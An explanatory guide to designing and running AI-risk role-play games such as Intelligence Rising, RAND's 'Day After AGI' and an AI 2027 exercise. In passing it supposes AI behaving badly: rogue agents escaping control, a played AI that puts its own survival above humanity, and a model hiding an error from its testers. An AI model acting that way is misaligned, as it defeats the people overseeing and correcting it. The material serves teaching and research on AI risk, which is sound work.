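# Role-play scenario games for exploring how AI could cause an existential catastrophe

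## What these games are and where they came from

Role-play scenario games about AI are exercises in which people act out how governments, companies and other groups might handle the arrival of very powerful AI systems. Researchers and policy staff use them to look for ways that arrival could end in catastrophe, and to let other people feel the pressures involved. Each player gets a briefing sheet describing their character's identity, knowledge, aims and powers. The character may be the US secretary of defense or the head of a company's AI lab, and players often know more about AI than about the job they are playing. The facilitator, who runs the game, starts by describing the state of the world, perhaps a few years from now. In each turn, players bargain with each other and choose a few actions, announce some, submit others to the facilitator in secret, and then learn the results. A turn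 may represent a week, or it may represent two years. After a few turns, a company may have deployed a system that nobody can switch off, governments may have agreed to stop development, or the time set for the game may have run out. The players then drop their roles, the facilitator reveals the secret moves, and everyone discusses what surprised them and which outcomes they don't believe.

### The vocabulary

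A *tabletop exercise* is a discussion-based game in which people in assigned roles decide how to respond to an unfolding scenario. The format is much older than concern about AI. Emergency teams use it to work out who would do what when something goes wrong, as the EA Forum's *Tabletop exercises* describes. *Wargame* is a broader term for a game in which human decisions drive a simulated conflict or crisis. Wargames need not be military, and companies play them to simulate broken supply chains and cyberattacks.

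*Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) sorts wargames by size. The smallest are decision games, which last an hour or two. Players get a prompt, answer questions about it and explain their answers. The answers usually don't affect the story. The largest wargames last several days, sometimes more than a week, and take from months to over a year to plan. Tabletop exercises fall between the two, as do most of the AI games.

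The *facilitator* tells the players the results of their actions. Deciding those results is called *adjudication*, and it can rely on judgement, fixed rules, dice or a mixture. Large wargames often leave this to a "white cell" of people who only adjudicate, while in a tabletop exercise one person often does everything. An *inject* is new information or a new event that the organisers introduce during play. In one game from RAND, the American policy research organisation, players spend the first turn dealing with a huge cyberattack of unknown origin, and then the organisers tell them that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. In the *debrief* after play, players leave their roles and discuss what happened and why.

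Four more terms describe what the games are about. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a collapse so deep that humanity never regains its prospects. *Alignment* is the problem of building AI systems that reliably pursue what people want from them. *Loss of control* means that AI systems act against their operators' wishes and nobody can readily stop or correct them. An *AI race* is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable system first. Each hurries partly because it expects the others to, which gives it a reason to spend less time on safety. The games connect these ideas. Players who have never thought about alignment have to decide whether to release a system they do not understand, because another team might release theirs.

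### From wargames to an AI role-play

*Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2020) traces role-play scenario games to Prussian military wargames of the late eighteenth century, in which two sides fought over a well-defined territory. The British army was using the method a hundred years later. In the 1950s RAND ran political games, whose players acted for governments rather than armies, and by the 1960s analysts were using games to explore nuclear catastrophe. RAND researchers later developed a crisis exercise called "The Day After", described in a 2003 RAND book on defence decision-making. RAND's current AI games are named and modelled after it.

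AI became a subject of these games late. In July 2017 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Michael Page, then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, tried out an AI strategy role-play with Shahar Avin of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. The game had three players and, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". Avin kept developing the exercise with James Fox and Ross Gruetzemacher over the next two years.

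They persisted in large part because the alternatives were weak. In *Exploring Artificial Intelligence Futures*, an essay he wrote before the structured game existed, Avin (2024) reviewed other ways of thinking about the future of AI. Novels and films have to entertain, and they tend to give AI a body. Experts writing from within one discipline make good arguments but poor predictions. Surveys record what people think but not why. Hobbyists already had role-playing games about machine revolts, but Avin thought these were prone to the same faults as fiction. He could not find a realistic game that experts and outsiders could play together.

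Avin and his co-authors also made a positive case for role-play, using a list of circumstances that suit it from earlier work by Parson and by Armstrong. Outcomes should depend on the interacting decisions of several parties, whose available choices nobody can list in advance. Large, complex organisations may have to work together. The decision-makers should be in conflict, and big changes should be expected, since forecasters can extrapolate small ones. A race to advanced AI plausibly meets all these conditions, which makes role-play reasonable to try but doesn't make any particular game accurate.

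The early games had almost no rules. Players chose their roles, from presidents and generals to advocacy groups and the UN, and could attempt anything they could think of. Sometimes the facilitator met each player beforehand for 15 to 30 minutes to develop the role. A game ran for four to eight turns, each covering one or two years. The organisers wanted players to be realistic but not timid, so they suggested that about one action in ten be something the player thinks has only a 10% chance of happening. One Cambridge game, with three people playing the presidents of the United States, China and the EU, ended in 2035. Unemployment was 17.1%, and the public was mostly content and living on a universal basic income. Several sources confirmed that somebody had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. The sources' confidence that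 it was safe ranged from 25% to 75%.

By early 2020 the team had tried its designs at more than 30 events, with anywhere from 3 to 70 participants. The free-form games varied so much that Avin and colleagues found it hard to see patterns across them, and the outcomes depended heavily on the facilitator's beliefs about AI. To give the games more structure, a larger group met for a five-day design workshop in Oxford in late summer 2019 and produced the first complete tabletop version of what became Intelligence Rising. It had four teams (two states and two technology companies), a limited number of actions per turn, and a technology tree showing which AI capabilities must come before others. The game builds towards *radically transformative AI*, its name for the most advanced AI in the game, which would have effects on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution.

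Gruetzemacher and colleagues argue that a game with only four teams can still produce a fairly plausible story, because very few companies, and the states that govern them, hold most of the power to steer AI. They also think a full-scale wargame with many more actors would probably be prudent if the resources are available.

A second workshop followed in February 2020. After the pandemic began, the team moved the game onto Google Slides and Discord, started testing the online version that April, and returned to in-person play in 2022. Facilitators noticed that players came up with more creative actions in person and got distracted by email when playing from home. Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators ran 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours, for groups including university courses, think tanks, AI companies and insurers. CSER now lists five versions, including an educational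 board game and a free-form role-play for large groups.

The game also has its own charity, Technology Strategy Roleplay. CSER dates its founding to 2022, and OpenCharities' *Technology Strategy Roleplay* gives its registration date as 7 November of that year. The charity is small, with an income of £306,497 in the year to April 2025, according to the Charity Commission's *Technology Strategy Roleplay* entry.

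Other organisations have taken up the method since 2025. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the report *AI 2027*, runs an exercise that starts from the report's forecast of superhuman AI by the end of 2027 and leaves the ending to the players. RAND published the first account of its "Day After AGI" games in October 2025, in *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). Around that time, Rich Girven of RAND counted 52 runs across nine scenarios. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI now counts hundreds of simulations. An April 2026 report in *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten exercises with 119 participants on a virus made with AI.

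The subject matter has widened too. In June 2026, speakers from Google DeepMind, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency and Technology Strategy Roleplay presented a game about AI in science at SXSW London's *Decision-Making at the Edge* (2026). In Labocine's *Intelligence Rising* (2026), a feature-length documentary directed by Elena Andreicheva, Yuval Harari and leaders from the EU, China and the United States play an AI wargame. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, by a game designer new to AI safety, suggests that a megagame, a format for very large groups, could draw people into the field. It opens with players gathered in Berkeley to test a design by D. Scott Phoenix.

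### What a game can be for

Avin and his co-authors tell organisers to settle the objective first. This advice is easy to agree with and then ignore, because most organisers want several things from a game at once. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise a 2020 review in which Elizabeth Bartels, who studies games as a tool for policy research, distinguished four kinds of policy game. They add teaching as a fifth use, and each use favours different design choices.

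Games for *exploring a system* draw out how experts think a problem fits together and how it might develop. The players need to know the subject, and someone has to write down their reasoning, since it matters more than who "wins". RAND's AI games come closest to this kind. In *Infinite Potential*, Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) used dedicated notetakers to record which issues the players struggled to make sense of, which capabilities they wished the government had, and which response plans they thought someone should write now.

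*Comparing conditions* means finding out how a change in circumstances changes decisions. The organiser needs many runs that differ in only one respect. For example, half the groups might read that a rival is six months behind, and the other half that it is level with them. The comparison fails if the facilitator improvises a different world for each group. Repeating a scenario unchanged also cannot isolate the effect of any fact in it. Smith and colleagues ran one scenario four times with different people, which gives some idea of how much the discussion depends on who takes part.

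A game meant for *finding new options* should draw out proposals that nobody had on their list, so it can't restrict players to a fixed menu of moves. Avin and his colleagues think conflict helps, because friction between opponents pushes players to invent things. The drawback of this open format is that two games may have almost nothing in common.

*Evaluating decisions* means judging what players did against a standard, which somebody has to write before play and apply the same way each time. Victory conditions are a poor substitute. The online version of Intelligence Rising, for example, has conditions under which a team wins and others under which everyone loses, but a team can make a reckless choice and still win through a lucky roll.

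Gruetzemacher and colleagues class Intelligence Rising as mainly a teaching game, and the first function on CSER's list is to make radically transformative AI and its risks feel more plausible, especially to policy teams and students. The designers set up the game so that companies race ahead and create problems for governments to clean up, unless the governments regulate or plan early. Building in a lesson this way is acceptable in teaching but not in research, because when companies outrun governments in play, the result partly reflects the design.

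Gruetzemacher and colleagues still think the game is useful for exploring plausible futures, because players can attempt almost anything. That seems right for identifying possibilities, since a teaching game can reveal a coherent sequence of events that the organisers had not thought of. Such a game is a much weaker guide to how often that sequence would occur.

The same logic applies to length. Gruetzemacher told Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) that his team had spent a lot of time trying to shorten Intelligence Rising and that "it just doesn't work"; the abbreviated version still takes about three hours. The game needs several turns to show players the later effects of early decisions, such as striking a bargain or neglecting a safety programme. RAND's designers chose two hours and no preparation because they wanted reactions to one crisis from as many kinds of people as possible,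 so a game had to fit into a busy person's afternoon. A summit game from Berlin is shorter still, at one hour.

### Four games side by side

The table draws on Avin and colleagues for the free-form games, on Gruetzemacher and colleagues and Axios for Intelligence Rising, and on Smith and colleagues for RAND. The AI 2027 entry is based on a session that Adler, an AI researcher who played the AI, describes in *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*.

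| Game | Length | Players | Roles | Who decides outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free-form AI role-play (2017–2019) | 4–8 turns of one or two years each | 3–70 | Players' choice: governments, companies, campaign groups, the UN | Facilitator, sometimes with a random number generator |
| Intelligence Rising | 4–5 hours; short version about 3 | Usually 8–12; up to 60 at conferences | Teams for two governments and two technology companies | Facilitator, helped by dice and by scores for each team's resources |
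| AI 2027 exercise | Several hours, in 30-minute rounds of a few months each | About 12 | Includes the US president, the chief of staff, the AI safety community and the AI itself | Facilitator from the AI 2027 team; dice set the AI's starting values |
| RAND "Day After AGI" | 2 hours, two turns | 10–16 | In the rogue-AI scenario, members of a US National Security Council committee | Organisers, who develop the scenario for both turns in advance |

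The last column matters most to anyone who wants to learn how a catastrophe might come about. In the free-form games, Intelligence Rising and the AI 2027 exercise, players can cause or prevent the disaster, and the facilitator's beliefs about AI help determine which happens. RAND's players start with the disaster already under way. Their game can show what experienced people would want to know and have at hand once AI agents are loose on the network, but it doesn't cover the decisions that let the agents loose. RAND calls its format a tabletop exercise, though the prepared second turn makes it similar to the decision game.

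## Writing the scenario, the roles and the briefings

The one-hour summit game from Berlin is a good place to see what an organiser has to write, because there is so little of it. Manuel Allgaier, who had previously run effective altruism groups in Berlin and across Germany, hosted two sessions at the EAGxBerlin conference in 2023, with about 35 people in each. Milli | Martin, Allgaier and __nobody (2023), in *AI Risk Scenario Roleplay*, then invited anyone interested to play it that November at the Chaos Computer Club, a hackers' association with rooms in Berlin. (Two of the three hosts go by their forum names.)

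The year is 2030. OpenAI has announced plans to train a model with superhuman abilities at almost everything, from analysing politics to writing code, trading shares and generating realistic video. It would work at human speed for $10 an hour. Some people dream of a world in which nobody has to work, and others are worried. Most experts see no evidence that the model is obviously misaligned, or that it is an agent with ends of its own, but they admit that they cannot guarantee its safety. If OpenAI gets permission, it will start training in two weeks and deploy the model in six. The White House has hurriedly called a five-day summit to agree on a response. Each player is one of the guests:

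- the US president (Allgaier suggests Hillary Clinton, or Joe Biden with the help of breakthroughs in anti-ageing research)
- the head of an AI company, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI or Daniela Amodei of Anthropic
- a prominent technical expert on AI safety, such as Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal
- the spokesperson for the G7 Working Group on AI Regulation
- the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that intercepts foreign communications

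The host introduces the game for 5 minutes. Players then have 10 minutes to choose a role, read the briefing and prepare, 30 minutes to play in groups of about five, and 5 minutes to wrap up. Each day of the summit lasts six minutes, and each player has about six minutes to talk over the whole game. In November, people could stay afterwards to discuss the game or play it again.

Allgaier came across the game while taking a course on AI governance, found it a useful complement to the usual academic approach, and developed it further. AI Safety Fundamentals' *AI Governance Course* teaches the risks of future AI systems and the policies proposed to address them, including how AI affects biosecurity, cybersecurity and defence. Role-play lets students use that material in discussion with someone who disagrees.

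Thirty-five people in groups of five make seven tables, all playing at once under one host. Unlike in Intelligence Rising, the tables have no facilitator to explain what the head of the NSA can and can't do. Players have only the scenario and their role sheets, so they will make up whatever the organiser left out.

### Where to start the story

When Allgaier chose 2030, it was seven years away. Players could believe that a superhuman model would exist by then and that the White House, the G7 and OpenAI would still have their familiar roles. The joke about Biden's age is a fair admission that the scenario compromises by combining 2030 technology with 2023 politics.

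Avin and colleagues made the same compromise in their early games, which started anywhere from 2020 to 2028 and ran through years of very fast progress. They did so partly for drama and partly because they did not know how to run a realistic role-play in the politics of 2050 or 2100. They told players about this bias in every debrief and conceded that the speed put some people off. Gruetzemacher and colleagues later wrote that the designers had set the pace of Intelligence Rising faster than their own median forecasts, so that players would leave thinking progress might surprise them. To the designers' chagrin, the faster pace turned out to be more accurate than those forecasts. One accurate guess doesn't show that the next will be right, but it is a reason not to dismiss a fast scenario just because its designers chose the speed for effect.

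A scenario can also start from today. *AGI development role-playing game*, a set of instructions by someone who had played Intelligence Rising with Dutch student groups, opens with events that have already happened or probably will within months. The game then runs for five rounds of three years each, so it ends 15 years ahead. The players move away from familiar politics gradually, but by the last round they are further from it than the players in Berlin were.

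I would worry less about the calendar than about how far the AI has got when play begins.

 

An organiser who wants to hear arguments about whether to build a system has to start the scenario before anyone builds it. In Berlin nobody has trained the model yet, so the summit can still refuse. The *AI 2027 Tabletop Exercise*, from the Montréal community for AI safety, ethics, and governance, opens in January 2028, when a leading US company has just built an AI that works like a remote employee and codes as well as its best engineers. Its players have to manage a system that already exists. RAND's game starts at a later stage still, when the rogue agents are already loose.

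An early start also requires someone with the power to refuse permission. The phrase "if granted permission" implies a licensing authority, but Allgaier's scenario doesn't identify one. Most players will assume that the president decides. The writer should state this in the president's briefing, or players may spend ten of their thirty minutes working out who is in charge.

### How much to settle about the danger

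Allgaier leaves open whether the model is dangerous, and settling the question either way would spoil the players' argument. If they knew the model would turn against people, they would discuss only how to stop it, and if they knew it was safe, they would discuss only employment policy.

Players can spend the whole game arguing about a fact that has been left open, though. In RAND's rogue-AI exercise, Smith and colleagues found that players wanted very different and incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI agent for the cyberattack. This was useful to RAND because it showed how much a real government would need to know who was responsible. At a Berlin table, the same question could use up the whole half hour. The organiser should leave a fact open if the disagreement about it is worth watching, and settle it if the disagreement would only get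 in the way.

If a scenario leaves the danger uncertain, it also needs to give players some evidence to argue over. In Berlin, the experts see no evidence of misalignment in a model that nobody has trained. Presumably they have looked at earlier models or at the plans, but a careful player will ask, and the answer matters a good deal to whoever plays the safety expert. A specific but ambiguous finding would give players more to discuss. For example, last year's smaller model might have hidden an error from its testers twice, and OpenAI and outside researchers might disagree about why. The company head could then argue that this was a bug, and the safety expert that it was a warning.

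The writer can give every player the same finding and doesn't need to slant it on each role sheet, because the players will do that themselves. Avin and colleagues cite an experiment by Babcock and others in which people interpreted the same briefing material differently according to the role they had to play. In an older experiment by Cyert, March and Starbuck, people with identical data made different forecasts depending on their role. An organiser who wants players to read the evidence at least once without a side to defend can hand out the scenario before the roles.

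If a game runs past deployment, the organisers have to choose how to determine whether the model was safe. Play in Berlin ends with the summit, before deployment, so the host never has to decide this.

### Who gets a seat

Avin and colleagues observed that the list of people with a stake in AI keeps growing, and their free-form games could include health ministries and weapons makers. Gruetzemacher and colleagues concluded from those games that teams that could neither develop advanced AI nor directly govern it had few actions available and tended not to change the outcome much.

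That lesson applies less well to Berlin, because a summit consists of people trying to persuade each other. Applying it would mean cutting the safety expert and the G7 spokesperson, since neither can train a model or forbid one, but an expert with no authority can still change the president's mind. A role is wasted if the player has nothing to do in that particular game, so the organiser should ask what each character will be doing ten minutes in. The G7 spokesperson is the weakest of the five roles by this test, unless the briefing gives them something to trade, such as the other members' willingness to adopt the same rules.

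No player represents China. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that China, campaign groups and competing AI companies all seem relevant, but explain that smaller groups allow more engagement. This is a reasonable choice for a thirty-minute discussion, but leaving out China affects the argument more than leaving out a campaign group would. Any player can say that China will build the model if America doesn't, and nobody can confirm or deny this on China's behalf, or offer a deal. Players then treat China's behaviour as fixed, when they could have negotiated with it. If there is room for a sixth player, that player should represent China.

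One role could probably cover both the Chinese government and the Chinese technology company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that in Intelligence Rising the two effectively acted as one team, spending most of their turns together around the same table without anyone telling them to.

Extra players can also divide an organisation into several roles. The Montréal session splits the leading AI company into its leadership and its safety team, so players can argue within the company as well as with other organisations. Avin and colleagues' eight-player version gave each company a chief executive and a head of its AI lab, and each country a president and a defence minister or secretary. The heads of rival labs sometimes formed alliances, which could not have happened with one player per company.

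The question a game is meant to explore can justify roles that would look odd in other games. *AGI animals wargame* explored whether the animal movement's plans would survive rapid AI progress. Its organisers first ran the AI 2027 exercise unchanged to learn how it worked, then wrote their own scenario with roles for meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates and funders. These groups would matter little in a race to superhuman AI, but the organisers wanted to know how the race would affect them.

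Avin and colleagues list a related shortcoming of their own games, which show the world from the position of powerful people and leave out the marginalised. A very large cast can reduce this problem. D. Scott Phoenix's The Endgame, described in *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design*, has about 40 players. But with a cast that large, nobody can follow the whole game. Players interviewed by the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences about an AI megagame held there repeatedly used the word "chaos", though not always as a complaint.

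### Whether someone plays the AI

In Berlin, no one plays the AI because the model doesn't exist yet. In the AI 2027 exercise, a player does take the role of the AI. When Adler played it, a dice roll determined that his AI wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of doing right by humanity if it had to choose.

Such a player spends the whole session looking for holes in everyone else's plans, which a facilitator who is also tracking a dozen people has less attention to do. Adler acknowledges that he is not a superintelligence and that a real one could probably think of better plans than his. A win against a human-played AI therefore shows only that the human side's plan survived a few hours of attack by an intelligent person. A loss is stronger evidence that the plan is flawed, although the AI's success also depends on what powers the facilitator allows it.

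A game doesn't need this seat if it ends before deployment, or if its purpose is to watch governments and companies deal with each other. If an organiser includes it, the person playing the AI needs a briefing as much as the person playing the president does. "You are misaligned" gives the player too little to act on. Adler's instruction was useful because it covered a choice he might have to make.

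### What a briefing has to hold

Avin and colleagues sometimes gave players a list of roles and a general framing, and asked them to do their own background reading. For the eight-player version, they wrote sheets for each organisation and character. In Berlin, players have ten minutes for choosing, reading and planning, so each sheet can be at most one page long.

Each character sheet needs a public position, which gives the player an opening line and tells everyone else what to expect. It also needs a private aim, which explains what the character is really after and should differ from the public position without contradicting it outright. The player needs some information that others lack, or they will have little reason to listen to this character in particular. The sheet must list the character's powers and what the character cannot do alone. It must also state the least the character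 can accept, because beginners tend to be agreeable and, without a minimum, will accept any terms to reach a deal before time runs out.

Of these, the private aim affects play most and is the easiest to get wrong. One player in Amsterdam suggested that it is easy to let your morals slide when you have material goals to achieve. If a company head's sheet mentions only market share, reckless play in that role is unsurprising and isn't good evidence of how real companies behave.

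In Intelligence Rising, the instructions to players can conflict with the scoring. In the player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the organisers ask each team to "embody the character and act as they may act", but they also give every team the same ways to win. One is to hold a three-point lead in military, cyber or soft power, or in budget, for a full turn. A president and a technology company presumably want different things, so players have to decide whether to stay in character or try to win. The Montréal organisers' instructions have no such conflict. They ask each participant to do what the actor realistically would, given its knowledge and incentives, which the organiser then has to supply.

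### A sample briefing

Allgaier's announcement gives the scenario and the roles but not the briefing sheets. The example below, with invented details, is a briefing for the head of the NSA in the Berlin scenario. This is the natural role for bringing China into the game, since no player represents China.

> **Illustration: briefing for the head of the NSA**
>
> You run the National Security Agency. You advise the president and do not make policy. In public, you say that America must keep its lead in AI and that OpenAI can go ahead once its computers are secure. Privately, you want your agency to have the model before any other part of the government does. Your analysts are fairly confident that a state laboratory in China could train an equally capable model within nine months. No other player knows this. You can tell any player some or all of it, or keep quiet, but you cannot reveal how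 your analysts know. If the president agrees, you can send staff to inspect OpenAI's security, which takes three weeks. You cannot stop the training yourself, but you will advise the president to reject any deal at the summit that lets training start before the inspection finishes.

The NSA's figure is deliberately set at three weeks. OpenAI wants to start in two, and a one-week disagreement is small enough to bargain over.

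One line of the scenario could be changed to put the Chinese laboratory at least three years behind. In the original version, the head of the NSA has good reason to mention China early, because it supports going ahead under the agency's supervision. The president hears that a year's pause would give away the lead, so the safety expert has to ask for tests that fit into a few months, and the players haggle over weeks.

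With a three-year gap, a year's pause would do little harm to America's position in the race. The safety expert badly needs to know this, but the head of the NSA has no reason to volunteer it, since a pause would also delay the agency's access to the model. Unless somebody asks the right question, the players will probably keep arguing as though China were close behind, as the NSA's public position implies. They may then learn in the wrap-up that they hurried for no reason. Changing only the gap on the sheet gives the NSA head a reason to hide a secret they would otherwise want to use in the argument.

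Changing the minimum has a more direct effect. If the inspection only has to finish before deployment, OpenAI can start training on time. The NSA and the company then agree almost immediately, leaving the safety expert as the only player with a reason to wait.

These are guesses about what players would do, but they are easy to check in the Berlin format. With seven tables, a host could give one version to four tables and the other to three. Seven games are far too few to measure a small effect, but the host would probably notice if players with different versions were discussing different things.

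Before printing anything, the writer should check whether any deal meets all five minimums. If the safety expert's minimum is a guarantee that the model is safe, no deal can, because the experts in the scenario have already admitted that they can't guarantee this. An organiser may want an impossible negotiation, but should know in advance that it is impossible.

### Secret weaknesses

*AGI development role-playing game* divides the sheet differently. The game makers give each group goals, resources for pursuing them and weaknesses that limit its actions, all modelled on real life and kept secret from the other groups. The instructions mention four groups but list five: the US and Chinese governments, Tencent, Alphabet and the AI alignment community. The alignment community is an addition to the four teams of Intelligence Rising, and it most needs good resources on its sheet because it doesn't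 govern a country or sell products.

Goals correspond to the private aim in the sample, and resources to powers. Weaknesses are a useful extra because, unlike powers, they give a group a reason to make concessions. A president may face an election, for example, or a company may depend on imported chips. But rivals can't exploit a weakness they don't know about, so a secret one affects play only if the group that has it restrains itself or the game makers enforce it. One remedy is to print each weakness on a rival's sheet as well, as something the rival has found out.

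The sheets have no place for a public position or a minimum. Groups with five rounds can develop both during play, but players with thirty minutes cannot. The instructions also let the game makers name a winner at the end, based on which group met its goals. The wording of the goals therefore matters even more, for the reason the player in Amsterdam gave.

### Casting

Berlin's groups of about five let everyone speak, and each player has their own character. Most games of Intelligence Rising put two or three people on each team. This helps anyone studying the game, because teammates have to explain their reasons to each other and a notetaker can listen. Larger groups are easier to manage when everyone is on the same side. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on games in Germany, the Netherlands and France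 that each cast 15 to 20 senior officials as members of a Cabinet. The officials had already seen up close the work of the people they were playing.

Most organisers can't get players like that. Avin and colleagues noticed that many people have some idea of what a US president cares about and can do, while far fewer have any idea about the head of a technology company or an AI lab. A good facilitator can fill some of these gaps during play. If there is no facilitator at the table, the sheets have to fill them, which is a reason to give the company head's powers more space than the president's.

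Allgaier welcomed newcomers to AI safety and recommended that they skim an introductory text beforehand. Intelligence Rising drew better-informed players. In at least 25 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues studied, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. In another 14 games, at least a couple of players did. The facilitators think this expertise made actions and stories more realistic. They also say players became better informed over the years, which moved the games towards the harder problems of racing and coordination.

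*AGI animals wargame* assigned roles according to each person's existing expertise. This should help with detail, but somebody who has spent ten years arguing for a position may keep arguing for it in the game. A teaching game can gain from giving people unfamiliar roles, since a campaigner has more to learn from an hour as the head of an AI company than from another hour as a campaigner.

The best available evidence on how well people play their roles, from the Intelligence Rising facilitators, is discouraging. Their players, mostly from the United States and Europe, were much more comfortable playing Western actors than China or a Chinese AI company. The facilitators add that it is unclear whether confident players were more accurate, so someone may play an American president fluently but inaccurately.

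Gruetzemacher and colleagues also report that players acting as the Chinese government tended to prioritize aligned AI, and that China was typically more responsible and predictable than the United States. The real government might behave that way too, but the pattern may partly reflect what the players knew. Of the 43 games, 34 took place in Europe or the United States, eight were online, one was in Singapore and none was in China. Players who know little about Chinese politics may portray a calm, unified state because they have never heard about the quarrels inside it, while acting out the quarrels in Washington that they do know about.

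The facilitators found that even US citizens were not adept at switching quickly from playing a president of one party to playing a president of the other. Intelligence Rising requires this because a dice roll decides a US election every two turns, and the same players may immediately have to play the new administration. Players portrayed new or re-elected Republican presidents in widely different ways. Gruetzemacher and colleagues interpret this variety as reflecting how uncertain the real course of events would be. But their remark about switching suggests a more mundane explanation, that the players were improvising a part they couldn't play.

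These observations come from the memories of three facilitators. They did not score anyone's portrayal against the behaviour of real officials, which would be hard to do for events that haven't happened. The remedies take little effort, so they are worth trying anyway. An organiser can write role sheets for both possible presidents before the game and give the new president's sheet to a different player. For China, a specialist could write the briefing, or sit beside the player and object when a move seems unrealistic.

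### How a bad sheet or a miscast role shows

A power missing from a briefing is the first fault to show, because the player keeps asking the host what the character is allowed to do. Weak private aims can look like success, since the players agree within five minutes and are all pleased, but nobody has given anything up. When players argue at length about a fact, such as whether OpenAI needs permission, the writer has usually left a gap in the scenario. If a secret never comes out and never affects what its owner does, it wasn't connected to anything the character wanted.

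A miscast player tends to describe the role from outside, saying what China "would probably want" instead of speaking as China. Others drop the role and give their own opinions, so the company head and the safety expert begin to sound alike. Silence is harder to interpret, because the player may be shy, may not know the character's job, or may have been given a character with nothing to do.

Running several tables at once helps separate these causes. If the G7 spokesperson goes quiet at six tables out of seven, the host should rewrite the sheet. If it happens at only one, the player is more likely the cause, and the host can hand them a note saying that the other G7 members have just telephoned and will follow whatever rule the summit adopts, provided it applies to every company.

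## Running the turns and deciding what happens

The host in Berlin can do little more than pass a note to a quiet player, because nothing that players attempt at the summit has to succeed or fail. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator has to decide the outcome of almost everything players attempt. Each turn, four teams each take two actions and direct their researchers, so the facilitator rules on eight actions and four research plans every half hour. Those rulings can shape an ending as much as the players' choices do, so anyone who wants to learn from the ending needs to know how the facilitator made them.

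### The rules of Intelligence Rising

In the player slides, *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, the four teams are the United States, China, Alphabet and Tencent, though some games use Microsoft or Baidu as a company team. A game lasts four to six rounds of about 30 minutes each. Each round represents two years, so a game covers eight to twelve years.

Every team has a score for each of four resources. *Soft power* is the influence a team uses to shape public opinion, attract researchers or get a law passed. *Hard power* is military force. *Cyber power* covers hacking and defending against hackers. The *budget* pays for staff and can strengthen the other three. A high score makes a team's actions more likely to work, and successful actions can raise its scores.

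A turn begins with negotiation. Each team then commits to two policy actions without seeing what the others have chosen. A team can try anything it can describe, from a visa scheme to a naval blockade. At least one action must be public, but the team can give the other to the facilitator in secret. Gruetzemacher and colleagues explain that the limit of two creates an "attention economy". A president who uses one action on an election campaign and the other on a trade dispute has none left for AI. The facilitator resolves all the actions together, so a team that is caught off guard can't respond until the next turn.

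Each team takes policy actions and also divides its AI researchers, or "talent", among projects on the technology tree. It can keep this work secret too. The tree has two lanes, one for AI that models language and the world, the other for AI that learns by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Each lane has four levels. Basic research unlocks new products and capabilities, each printed on a card with its reward. At the first level of the language lane, for example, the paper "General Language Model" adds one unit of talent, the product "Prompt Continuation" adds a point of budget, and the capability "Automated Propaganda" adds a point of soft power.

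An earlier version of the tree had more branches. Avin and colleagues found that the growing number of options could overwhelm players, who then chose at random, took the first project that looked good enough or fixed on one distant technology. CSER says the designers later simplified technology development and the handling of unusual actions, among other changes, to keep the exercise focused on its main objectives and make it easier to evaluate.

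At the fourth level, basic research leads to two kinds of radically transformative AI. One is AGI, which in this game means a single agent pursuing goals. The other is *comprehensive AI services*, a large collection of specialised systems that together can do the same range of work without one agent in charge.

New products also bring "concerns", which are harms that the designers wrote in advance and that players can use actions to reduce. Unaddressed harms and hostile acts between the United States and China lower *global stability*, which starts at 7 out of 10. Every second turn, the facilitator rolls for the US election, after taking into account factors such as unemployment, unrest and foreign interference.

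A team can win by holding a three-point lead in one resource for a full turn or by developing radically transformative AI safely. Everyone loses if stability reaches zero or if anyone develops that AI without sufficient safety measures.

When a team is ready to deploy, the facilitator almost always offers it the option to wait. If the team goes ahead, a dice roll determines whether its system is safe. Several teams can deploy on the final turn, in which case each makes its own safety roll, and a single unsafe system spoils the ending for everyone. Facilitators have differed somewhat in how they decide how safe a system is. They can also use a check that lets a team secretly break a treaty.

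The facilitator plays everyone outside the four teams, and can introduce a startup as a shock event or announce that an outside laboratory has made a breakthrough. If all four teams agree to stop research, the facilitator still has to decide whether research stops.

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", a prepared set of policies that reflects newer scholarly work on governing the most advanced AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues left out every game that used the tree, so the lessons they drew from 43 games describe the older version. Government players in that version had to invent regulation from scratch, so the tree could well change how governments play.

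### One turn with numbers

Under the basic dice rule in the player slides, the facilitator rolls several six-sided dice for an action, and a 5 or 6 is a success. One die succeeds a third of the time. The chance of at least one success is 56% with two dice, 70% with three, 80% with four and 87% with five.

The slides don't specify how many dice an action gets or how many successes it needs. The turn below uses invented rules for this, and its scores and rolls are also invented. A team rolls one die per point of the relevant resource and needs one success. If another team resists, the acting team needs more successes than that team. Research follows the 2020 version that Avin and colleagues describe, with one die for each unit of talent on a project.

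It is the second turn. Stability is still at 7, and Alphabet developed the General Language Model in secret last turn. Nobody uses hard power, so the table leaves it out.

| Team | Public action | Secret action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (soft 5, cyber 4, budget 5, talent 2) | Require labels on political messages written by AI | Pay for better government network security | 2 on safety |
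| China (soft 4, cyber 5, budget 5, talent 2) | Pay researchers abroad to come home | Steal Alphabet's unpublished research | 2 on safety |
| Alphabet (soft 4, cyber 3, budget 5, talent 5) | Recruit researchers | Lobby senators against the labelling law | 3 on Prompt Continuation, 2 on safety |
| Tencent (soft 3, cyber 3, budget 4, talent 4) | Recruit researchers | Pay for better network security of its own | 4 on an agent that learns in simulated worlds |

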